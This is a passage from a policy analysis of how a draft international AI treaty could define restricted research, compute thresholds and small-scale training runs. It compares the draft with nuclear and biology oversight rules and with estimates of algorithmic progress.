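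Gorwitz and colleagues admit that MCNP has numerous civilian uses and that many Western universities run it. Section T forbids simulating a nuclear explosive device, and a calculation that would be useful to someone simulating a device does not obviously count as simulating one.

The allegation therefore relies mainly on the pattern and on Iran's history. Gorwitz and colleagues cite an Iranian document, which the *Times* of London revealed in 2009, about using universities as cover for work on a neutron source. It proposed hiring graduate students, who might not have known what the work was for. Gorwitz and colleagues think that the recent papers similarly spread weapons work across universities and keep a pool of skilled people ready. This is plausible, but it depends on judging the purpose of the research, which the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

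Iran has consistently denied seeking nuclear weapons. In 2017, Blanc noted that the US intelligence community had regularly reaffirmed its finding that Iran halted its weapons programme in 2003, and he cited an IAEA report from that August confirming that the agency was verifying Section T. Gorwitz and colleagues write that nobody ever implemented the section seriously and that some of its designers thought it unverifiable. Both accounts could be true if the agency was trying to verify the section but had few ways to detect a simulation. The United States left the deal in 2018, so by 2024 Section T was more a standard for judging Iran than a working rule.

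An AI treaty that listed forbidden software would have the same difficulty. Most parts of the code that trains a forbidden system would also be used to train lawful ones, and researchers could develop each part in a separate, innocent-looking project.

### Thresholds and why they go out of date

A threshold replaces a word like "suitable" with a number. Under the Iran deal, Iran could enrich uranium to at most 3.67 per cent, could run no more than 5,060 first-generation centrifuges at its main plant, and needed the Joint Commission's approval to build hot cells (shielded chambers for handling radioactive material) larger than six cubic metres. An inspector can check such limits without judging anyone's intent, and the plant's operator can check them before starting work. Scher and colleagues similarly expect the MIRI draft's numerical caps to prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative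 language.

People still have to measure the quantity that a threshold limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They then argued for years about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, because American scientists had to estimate the size of the explosions from seismic waves and disagreed about how to convert the readings. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, after the two governments had agreed on better ways to measure the tests.

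A threshold need not mark a natural boundary. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent, although nothing special happens to uranium at that level. Blanc objects that a precise limit permits everything just below it. This objection has less force if negotiators set the limit well short of danger, because they have then accepted the work below it. But the margin can be smaller than it looks, because enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent takes more than half the work needed to reach weapons grade, about 90 per cent. The deal therefore needed other limits as well, including on centrifuges.

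The danger at a given threshold can also change over time. A cap on the number of centrifuges achieves less if each machine enriches faster, so for ten years the deal also restricted which advanced models Iran could test with uranium. This problem is harder for the MIRI draft's caps on computation, because algorithms keep improving. A cap can also become too strict, since cheaper chips would eventually let hobbyists exceed a limit that only companies could reach when negotiators set it. Someone therefore needs the authority to change the limit, and governments will worry about how that authority might be used.

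### The effects test in American biology policy

An effects test judges research by the result it can be expected to have. Some biologists, for example, alter pathogens to learn how they might become more dangerous. In 2011, two teams reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Critics call some of this work reckless, while its defenders consider it necessary for vaccines and early warning. Both sides accept that the scientists' motives are usually good, so a purpose test would not settle the argument.

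The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined a list with an effects test. Research fell under its first category only if it involved a listed pathogen or toxin, if researchers could reasonably anticipate one of nine outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, and if their institution or funder judged that the results could easily be used to cause serious harm. "Reasonably anticipated" meant that relevant experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excluded outcomes that were technically possible but highly unlikely. The policy's category for potential pandemic pathogens had no fixed list and included any pathogen that researchers could reasonably expect to become one.

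In May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. Reason (2025) reported that the order also broadened the definition of such research. By the time of that report in September, the deadlines for the new restrictions had passed. The replacement policy came out in July 2026.

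The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It prohibits federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, more resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), written for a federation of biology societies, also contrasts the old reliance on a limited list of pathogens with the new focus on potential consequences.

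The policy still contains a list, but of outcomes instead of pathogens. "Seeks" is a test of purpose, so it would cover a scientist who tried to make a virus more transmissible and failed. "Achieves" covers accidental results. Only the words about substantial risk require a forecast.

The condition about consequences for society limits what the policy prohibits. Scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so that they can test drugs on the animals, and this technically alters the virus's range of hosts. The policy prohibits such work only if it could also cause something like a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, which is one of the government's examples. Where research might contribute to medical countermeasures, under the policy, reviewers should weigh that benefit against the possible harm.

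The line between prohibited research and research that needs review is less clear. If a project could "potentially" have one of the seven outcomes, an independent body examines it before the government will fund it. If the risk is "substantial", the government will not fund it. The policy defines "potential" as a non-trivial likelihood in the judgment of experts, almost exactly as the 2024 policy did, but it never defines "substantial". The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) claims in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that a "single, clear standard" has replaced several complex and subjective policies. This claim is hard to accept because the government removed the list of pathogens, which was the least subjective part of the 2024 policy.

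Procedure makes up for some of this vagueness. Researchers must attest in writing whether their proposal falls under the definition. The independent body, which aims to decide cases within 90 days, may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly starts to meet the definition must halt it immediately and tell the funder within 24 hours. Failure to report can lead to the loss of up to five years of federal funding. These rules make an effects test more workable, because researchers who are unsure of their forecast have someone to ask and know what to do if it proves wrong.

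The restrictions have drawbacks. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) describes infectious disease experts who fear that they will weaken preparation for outbreaks. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that officials had already flagged would stay paused until NIH, the main American funder of medical research, had set its own requirements. Some scientists therefore faced a pause of well over a year.

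The policy also applies only to scientists and institutions that take federal money. American oversight generally does not cover private laboratories, apart from rules on possessing certain dangerous agents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). A footnote in the 2026 policy states that stopping all such research would require further legislation. Companies do most frontier AI development with their own money, so an AI ban that relied on conditions on federal funding would not cover most of that work.

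The US Government also does not restrict purely computational biology, even when researchers use it to design new pathogens, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor the overlap of biology and AI. Section T, by contrast, does restrict bomb simulations. The biological rule is reasonable if a laboratory must still make the pathogen, because reviewers can intervene at that stage. AI research has no such later stage, because the dangerous product is itself a set of numbers that a computer calculates.

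### The structure of Article VIII

Article VIII of the MIRI draft, which restricts research, uses nearly all of these methods. It begins with an effects test, under which the agreement "restricts only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification". The verification clause matters because some research could make the treaty unenforceable without making any AI system more capable, for example by letting developers train models on scattered computers that inspectors cannot find.

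The article then lists four categories of restricted research. The second contains two different tests, so the table splits it.

| Restricted research | Limiting condition | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods for general-purpose AI | They would "significantly" raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed | Expected effect |
| Distributed or decentralised training | It would enable ASI development outside monitored facilities | Expected effect |
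| Training methods that avoid the computation limits | The methods are "specifically optimized" to do so | Purpose, judged from the design |
| Advances in making AI-relevant chips or their components | None | List |
| Design of faster or more efficient AI chips | None | List |

It is unclear whether research on the list must also meet the opening test. The word "only" suggests that the treaty does not restrict research, even in a listed category, unless it materially advances towards ASI or undermines verification. But the list begins with "Restricted research includes", which suggests that everything on it is restricted automatically.

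Suppose a chemist develops a light-sensitive coating that reduces defects in phone chips and, as a side effect, in AI chips. On the automatic reading, her work is restricted because it advances the making of AI-relevant chips. On the other reading, it is restricted only if someone first shows that the coating brings ASI closer or makes cheating easier. The commentary by Scher and colleagues supports the automatic reading, since it describes the article as banning research into more efficient AI chips without any further condition. The word "includes" also means the list is not exhaustive, so research outside the four categories could still be restricted under the opening test.

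The article exempts research on specific applications under two slightly different conditions. The first paragraph leaves such work unrestricted if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities "toward ASI levels". The second "permits and encourages" it if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities, with no mention of ASI. A project that made models a little better at everything, without bringing ASI noticeably closer, would satisfy only the first condition. The draft's examples of specific applications also vary in breadth. Medical diagnosis is fairly narrow, but "scientific discovery" could include nearly every kind of reasoning that researchers want AI to do.

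### Controlled research, prohibited research and teaching

A division of the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical authority, classifies all restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments must monitor controlled research and make it available to the division, and they must stop prohibited research. Article VIII gives no criterion for telling the two apart, and both meet the same definition of restricted research. American biology policy similarly separates research that needs review from research that loses funding, but there the words "potential" and "substantial" at least indicate that the difference is one of risk.

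The parties must not "assist, encourage, or share" prohibited research. The draft's examples include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing and providing controlled tools or chips. Scher and colleagues want to prevent a project from escaping the treaty by being split among countries. If a company in one country hired an engineer in a second to remotely operate chips in a third, each government would have to stop the part in its own country.

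In its ban on teaching, the article does not specify whether "prohibited research" means only new work or also existing results. Thousands of university courses explain how to train large networks efficiently. If the term covered only new work, lecturers could keep teaching published methods. If it also covered existing results, a government might have to remove chapters from textbooks that students around the world already own. The first reading is more workable, but it might make a prohibited discovery lawful to teach once it leaked.

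Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treats information about making nuclear weapons as secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. It is unclear whether this rule is constitutional. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech. An AI treaty would raise the same question for far more people, since many more write about machine learning than about warheads.

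### Testing "significantly" and "dramatically"

The first listed category depends on two adverbs, which work well enough in extreme cases. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, a gain equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Hardly anyone would deny that this was dramatic, whereas fixing a bug that slowed training by one per cent is not.

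Most research falls in between, and small improvements accumulate. Suppose eleven laboratories each find a method that saves ten per cent of the computation. If the savings multiply, a developer who uses all eleven methods needs only about 31 per cent of the original computation (0.9 multiplied by itself eleven times). That is more than a threefold improvement, as much as the whole field has typically achieved in a year. Judging each project separately would therefore allow most of the progress that the treaty is meant to stop.

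The effect of research is also hard to know in advance. "Attention Is All You Need" presented the transformer in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages, and a reviewer that year might reasonably have classed it as research on a specific application. The word "would" in Article VIII implies a forecast, but many researchers run experiments because they cannot forecast the results.

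"Significantly" is also hard to apply because it refers to movement "toward superintelligent performance". The draft defines superintelligence as the ability to destroy humanity, which gives an endpoint but no scale for how far a model is from it. If a new method raised a model's score on a programming test by five points, nobody could say how much of the remaining distance it had covered. A scientist who believes that neural networks will never lead to superintelligence could conclude in good faith that no work on them is significant, while MIRI's researchers would reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Virologists, by contrast, generally agree on what it means for a virus to spread more easily between ferrets, even though they disagree about how likely a laboratory leak is.

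Negotiators could replace the adverbs with a number, for example by restricting any method that saves more than 20 per cent of the computation at the same test score. Researchers would know the rule, but Blanc's objection would apply in full. A laboratory could publish a method that saved 19 per cent, then another, and nobody could be certain how much a method saved until someone had run the experiment.

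Borrowing from biology looks more promising. The treaty could cover work that relevant experts would expect, with a non-trivial likelihood, to produce a significant improvement, and require anyone who made one unexpectedly to stop and report it. The MIRI draft already includes some of the necessary procedures. Article VIII lets researchers ask the technical body whether their work is restricted, and Article IX requires each government to set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. A lone researcher could not confidently judge what counts as "significant", but an office that answered questions and kept a record of its answers could gradually define the word. Researchers would depend much more on that office's judgement than on the treaty's text, and the office would have to resolve the disagreement about where neural network research will lead.

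### The technique whitelist

Under Article IV, the Coalition Technical Body keeps an "AI Technique Whitelist" of permitted methods. Training runs above the monitoring threshold may use only these methods, and the American and Chinese inspectors who approve such runs check the training code against the list.

Under a whitelist, a new invention is unlawful until someone approves it, so the authorities need not predict what researchers will invent, as they must when they list banned activities. Scher and colleagues also expect a whitelist to help expose secret research, because an unfamiliar method in a company's code would be evidence that somebody had developed it.

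The drawback is that innocent developers have to wait. A hospital group with a new way of training a model on medical scans would need approval for the method as well as for the run, and Article IV gives no standard for deciding which methods to admit. It also does not define how much a method must change to count as a new technique. Engineers constantly adjust how quickly a network learns or in what order it receives its data. Inspectors would have too much to approve if every adjustment counted, but if only major changes did, a developer could assemble something quite new from small approved steps. The technical body would approve a set of small modifications before each run, which helps with routine adjustments but leaves the body to judge where a new technique begins.

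The whitelist does not apply below the monitoring level, where only the much vaguer Article VIII restricts a researcher's choice of method.

### Who may change the rules

Lists and thresholds both need updating, and the MIRI draft allows much faster changes than most treaties do. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, may immediately change the computation limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts thirty days and then needs the Executive Council's approval. By comparison, the White House has to review its biology policy only every four years, though it may do so sooner.

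The ordinary procedure is less clear. Article VIII allows the technical body to modify the categories of restricted research "in accordance with the process described in Article III". But Article III's general list of provisions for which the Director-General proposes changes covers only Articles IV, V, VI, VII, IX and X. Article VIII appears only in the emergency clause. This is probably an oversight, but read literally, it would allow the categories to change quickly in an emergency and leave no clear route for routine revision.

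Speed also creates a problem of fairness. Article IX requires governments to punish people who conduct restricted research, so a decision by one international official could make a laboratory's work illegal overnight. Many legal systems require a criminal law to give people fair warning, and some legislatures would object to letting a foreign body define a crime. Governments could reduce the problem by using emergency changes only to order people to stop work, and punishing only those who continue after receiving notice.

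The thirty-day limit protects researchers from a permanent ban by decree, but it also weakens the emergency power. If the Director-General restricted a new training method that American companies had just discovered, the United States could use its Council veto to let the restriction lapse after a month. China could do the same for its own companies.

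## Small-scale training experiments

Before an AI company commits months of computing to one large model, its engineers train many small ones. A small run may use a few chips for an afternoon and produce a model with no commercial value, but it helps the engineers choose methods and estimate how well a much larger model would perform. University researchers train models of the same size without planning to train a larger one. The drafters of a ban would therefore have to decide whether a run can be too small to prohibit, and whether many small runs could together count as prohibited preparation.

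### Forecasting a large model from small ones

Engineers usually follow a language model's progress by its loss, the average error in its predictions of the next fragment of text. A model with a loss of 2.3 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers use more computation, and a scaling law is an equation for that curve. One common form is:

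L(C) = c + a · C⁻ᵇ

L is the loss and C is the training computation in FLOP. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants a and b depend on the training method and the data. Developers estimate all three constants by training several small models and fitting the curve to the results.

Suppose a laboratory trains models with 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP and measures losses of 2.99, 2.60 and 2.33. The first tenfold increase in computation lowered the loss by 0.39 and the second by 0.27, about 70 per cent as much (which makes b roughly 0.155). If the pattern holds, three more tenfold increases will lower the loss by about 0.19, 0.13 and 0.09. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would then have a loss of about 1.9, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely continuations, compared with ten for the 10²¹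 FLOP model. The three small runs together use about a thousandth of the computation of the large one.

I made these losses up for illustration, but they lie close to a curve that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. The forecast is also sensitive to small changes in the measured losses. If the laboratory had measured the third loss as 2.35, the same method would give a loss of about 2.0 for the large model. Developers therefore fit the curve to many more than three runs.

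Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published an early version of this idea in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They found errors in translation, speech recognition and other tasks fell predictably as they added training data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI fitted similar curves for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). That year OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the model's loss stayed close to the trend.

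Forecasts of this kind can also mislead. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers who followed OpenAI's curves had been training models that were too large on too little data. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the company's earlier 280-billion-parameter model, although both took about the same computation to train.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes using this method to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's total, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right, the largest model used for the prediction needed at most about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little to be monitored under the MIRI draft. The report also says that some of GPT-4's abilities remained hard to predict, so a developer cannot learn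 everything a model will be able to do from an accurate forecast of its loss.

Small runs also help engineers choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training, such as how much the parameters change at each step. The best settings for a small model used to be wrong for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues described a way of scaling a network that keeps the best settings nearly the same. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, and beat OpenAI's published results for a model of that size. The tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as the large run.

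Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that, according to people in the industry, many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly at scale, and some important methods give different benefits in small and large runs. Developers therefore also need medium-sized tests, which are harder to hide. But Scher also cites an estimate that researchers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models.

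### The share of computing that goes to experiments

The best public estimates of how AI companies divide their spending on computing for research and development come from the research institute Epoch AI. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the final training runs for released models at 9.6 per cent of that spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (text that a model generates for training), basic research and models the companies never released.

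OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, while the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax spent $216 million and $141 million over roughly comparable periods. Denain and Wu took the Chinese totals from stock-market filings but estimated the cost of the final runs, so the percentages are approximate. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's figure for final runs excludes "derisking runs", which are rehearsals for a large run.

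Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained the purpose of small experiments before a final training run in the newsletter Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing". A failed experiment costs little compared with a failed final run, which can waste months and a great deal of money.

A limit on the size of a single run might therefore affect only a small part of what a leading company does to prepare a model. The size of that part is uncertain. Denain and Wu measured spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments, so experiments probably make up a smaller share of operations than of spending. Denain and Wu also did not separate experiments by size. Some derisking runs at the largest companies probably exceed 10²² FLOP, and inspectors would see those.

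Denain and Wu also point out that if exploration accounts for most of the cost, a competitor who learns what worked can copy the result for a fraction of the price. In that case, a government under a ban could finish most of the expensive work in small runs and delay the prohibited run until it left the agreement.

### The MIRI draft's limits and their arithmetic

Article IV of the MIRI draft regulates each training run by its size.

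| Computation in one run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report, approval or monitoring | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden | More than 73 days |
| Any run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | More than 2 years |

A developer who wants to do a training run in the monitored range must first give the technical body all the training code and data, along with an estimate of how much computation the run will use. The body may ask for copies of the model during training and may order a pause if it sees worrying abilities.

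The last column uses 16 H100s because the draft lets owners keep clusters up to that size outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits, and run at half their rated speed. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion FP8 operations a second, so 16 of them at half speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, they take about 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues conclude that an owner of undeclared chips could easily reach the monitoring level but would find it "somewhat impractical" to reach the prohibited one.

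Their conclusion does not hold for post-training. The same cluster would pass the 10²³ FLOP limit after 73 days, and the weights of many powerful models are already public. Much post-training today relies on reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu assume it runs at 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's rated speed. At those rates the cluster would need six months to two years to reach the limit, which a patient team could still manage.

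In a year, one such cluster could complete about 50 runs just below the monitoring level, 500 runs of 10²¹ FLOP, or 5,000 of 10²⁰. Each option totals about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. These figures assume the chips run at half their rated speed, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. At the 15 to 35 per cent that Denain and Wu assume for pre-training, the cluster would complete 15 to 35 of the largest unmonitored runs. Under the draft's assumptions and Denain and Wu's rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, each of these runs would cost about $4,000 to $8,000, which a university department could afford.

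### Whether to add small runs together

The MIRI draft already counts some groups of runs as one, because its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". If a laboratory trains 100 models of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP each to find the best settings, the whole search uses 2 × 10²² FLOP and needs approval, although each model is far below the limit. However, the draft does not define "large-scale", and without the laboratory's notes an inspector could hardly tell one search of 100 models from 100 unrelated experiments. It is also unclear whether training a series of increasingly large models to fit a scaling law counts as a search.

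The draft has no explicit rule for repeated training of the same model. A developer could post-train a public model with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, save it, and resume training the next week. If each week's work is a separate run, the developer's total could exceed the post-training ceiling several times over within a year without needing approval. An inspector would probably call this a single run with pauses, and Article II can support that reading, but the drafters should state the rule explicitly.

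The European Union has written more detailed counting rules, because its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to count all computation that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". If a developer merges the weights of several models, it must add up the computation used to make all of them. If it generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30 per cent.

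The Commission does not count computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans". Its examples include failed experiments with synthetic data and exploratory research that leads to more efficient training techniques. Developers may also leave out the computation used for evaluations and for training a "parent" model whose outputs they use to teach a new one.

These rules would work well in a ban for repeated post-training, because every round contributes to the same model and therefore counts. They would not cover experiments. That is reasonable for the EU, which uses computation as a rough measure of what a finished model can do, because an abandoned experiment contributes to the finished model only through what the engineers learnt. But a ban on preparation is concerned with that learning. The exemption for parent models would also be dangerous, because a developer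 could train a powerful model, use it to teach a smaller one, and count only the smaller model's computation.

The phrase "lessons learnt by humans" may also soon be outdated. Companies increasingly have AI agents run experiments, and an agent could read the results and change the training recipe without any person learning anything. Read literally, the exemption would not cover the computation used in such an experiment, but the Commission has given no sign that it considered these cases.

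A stricter rule could count all the experiments in one project together toward the limit. Investigators could apply it to a company with good records, but a company trying to avoid the limit would describe its work as many projects. Regulators could instead give each chip owner a yearly allowance. This would be easier to check, but a large university with hundreds of research groups would use up its allowance quickly, while a determined developer could spread its work among several firms.

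Both options also rely on the amount of computation, which hardly measures the danger of unrelated experiments. If 50 students each repeat a published experiment, they use as much computation as a laboratory testing 50 new ideas, but only the laboratory learns anything that brings ASI closer. A treaty should therefore add up all training of the same model, including merged and restarted versions, and count a hyperparameter search as one run. It should not add up unrelated experiments, because their danger depends on what the researchers find out.

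### Free under Article IV, restricted under Article VIII

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research into much better training methods. It makes no exception for the small runs that Article IV leaves unrestricted, which puts the two articles in tension. Suppose a graduate student tests a new training algorithm in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, which takes less than two hours on 16 chips. Under Article IV, she does not have to tell anyone. But if the algorithm would dramatically reduce the computation needed for general-purpose models, her work is restricted research under Article VIII, and her government must monitor or stop it.

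Scher and colleagues seem to intend both articles to apply. They write that small-scale training probably poses minimal risk, but their claim that the chip limit is sufficient relies on the research restrictions. On this reading, Article IV exempts a small run only from the size rules, and the student must still ask whether her method falls under Article VIII. The drafters could make this clear by adding "subject to Article VIII" to the exemption. Without those words, a defence lawyer could fairly argue that a specific permission to train without oversight overrides a general restriction on research.

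Even with the two articles reconciled, the student cannot always know in advance whether her two-hour run is lawful, because that may depend on whether her algorithm works. Most such algorithms fail, in which case she has probably done nothing restricted, but if hers succeeds, the run may have been unlawful from the start.

Forecasts made with established methods may fall outside the ban. A company could train a dozen small models with published techniques, fit a scaling law, and work out the cheapest way to carry out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Every run would be below the monitoring level, and none of the categories listed in Article VIII clearly covers the work, because the company would have invented no new method. Yet few activities look more like preparation for a forbidden run. The only provision that might apply is Article I's ban on seeking to develop ASI, and an accuser would have to prove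 that this was the company's aim.

### Subcritical nuclear experiments

Nuclear states also run experiments that stop short of a prohibited explosion. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, bans "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. According to the Arms Control Association, the US State Department says the negotiating governments agreed to prohibit any explosion that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. A chain reaction is supercritical when it grows exponentially and subcritical when it dies out.

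On that basis the United States considers subcritical experiments lawful. Scientists at its Nevada site use conventional explosives to put plutonium under pressure and study how it behaves. They had conducted 28 experiments by August 2014, and Russia had reportedly conducted some since 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Neither the treaty nor the American moratorium on testing prohibits them (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Britain and France also keep to a "zero-yield" standard (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

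The treaty has never entered into force, because nine states that must ratify it have not done so. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms-control experts, argues that signatories such as the United States, Russia and China still have a legal duty not to act against its object and purpose. The moratorium looks less secure than it did. In October 2025 President Trump ordered a resumption of nuclear testing on an "equal basis" with other countries, although VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre on disarmament, notes that it was at first unclear whether he meant explosions or missile tests.

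Subcritical experiments are a weaker precedent for exempting small AI runs than they first appear, because the nuclear line rests on physics. A subcritical experiment cannot turn into a nuclear explosion, however long it continues. Nothing comparable happens at 10²² FLOP. The loss follows the same scaling law on both sides of that limit, and a developer can carry a small run past it by continuing to train.

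The test ban forbids nuclear explosions but not preparation for them, whereas the 2017 treaty, as the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reads it, treats subcritical tests as prohibited development. Under the NPT, a non-nuclear-weapon state that compressed plutonium with explosives would struggle to offer a peaceful explanation. The same experiment can therefore be lawful under one treaty and breach another. Article IV of the MIRI draft resembles the test ban because it regulates the size of training runs, while Articles I and VIII resemble the 2017 treaty.

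American scientists can learn a lot from a subcritical experiment partly because they can compare it with records of more than a thousand explosive tests. A country that has never tested a weapon would learn less. Similarly, a company that has already trained very large models can learn more from small runs than a new laboratory can, because it knows how its small runs relate to large ones. An exemption for small runs would therefore be worth more to today's leading developers than to anyone else.

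Verification is difficult in both cases. Explosive tests with a very low yield can be hard to detect without equipment on site, according to the Arms Control Association's *A Former Nuclear Test Site's New Role*. In June 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the US nuclear weapons agency, offered to let other countries observe American subcritical experiments with radiation detectors if they allowed the same in return. The parties to an AI ban could make similar visits to declared laboratories, but their observers would have to understand the method a small training run was testing, while nuclear observers need to establish only whether a chain reaction grew.

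### Rulings under the four tests

Under a purpose test, a small run is lawful unless the facts connect it to a plan for a prohibited system. A student's experiment would pass easily. A company that trained a series of small models and circulated a forecast for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would give investigators something close to the evidence Foster described, although it could reply that it only wanted to know what its rivals might achieve.

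Article VIII's list permits small runs that use established methods but prohibits tests of a much better general-purpose training method. It does not cover using small runs to forecast the results of larger ones. Drafters could add a ban on using small runs to plan a run above 10²⁴ FLOP, much as Section T added computer models of nuclear explosive devices. They would need an exception for the technical body, which would need such forecasts to set its limits.

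**Threshold.** Any run below 10²² FLOP is lawful, provided that the developer counts all training of the same model and treats a hyperparameter search as one run. This is the only one of the four rules that a researcher can apply by arithmetic alone. But at the historical rate of algorithmic progress, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP would match what 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today. The EU already has this problem. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and governments had urged the Commission to update its 2023 threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

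Under an effects test, most small runs are lawful because experts would not expect any particular one to bring ASI materially closer. A run that tests a method with promising early results needs review first, even if it takes only an hour. A researcher who gets an unexpectedly large improvement should stop, report it and wait for a decision before repeating the run at a larger size, as the American biology policy requires when an experiment becomes dangerous. She would not be punished for the original run, since nobody could reasonably have expected the result.

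## Research on better algorithms

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as large training runs because better training methods would gradually undo any fixed limit on computation. The case for restricting research depends largely on how fast training methods would keep improving under a ban.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the computation it saves. One training method is twice as efficient as another if it reaches the same test score with half the FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier, but it does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Epoch AI infers from such comparisons that training efficiency improves by a factor of two to five each year.

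The MIRI draft's figure of a threefold gain each year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They fitted a scaling law to test results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023, with a model's parameters and training data counting for more each year. They estimated that the computation needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with an error range of 5 to 14 months, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times. The estimate leaves out post-training. It also assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which one of the researchers has since called clearly false in Epoch AI's newsletter.

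Two estimates from December 2025 are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models, in which the company had used the same methods at several sizes, and estimated how much capability rises when computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They called this k. The leading models' yearly gain in capability beyond what their extra computation explained was Δb. The yearly gain in efficiency, g, follows from the two:

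g = e^(Δb / k) = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k is in the exponent, small errors in it change the estimated gain a lot. Using only the LLaMA 2 models gives a gain of about 4 times a year, and using only the LLaMA 3.1 models gives about 20 times. The full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

The other estimate, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), concerns how quickly the computation needed to match existing capabilities falls. For each level of capability, the author drew a line through the successive models that reached it with less computation than any before. The median line implies a 16-fold gain per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement implies a 60-fold gain. Many of these lines rest on only a handful of models, and Epoch AI notes that one implied a 30,000-fold gain per year.

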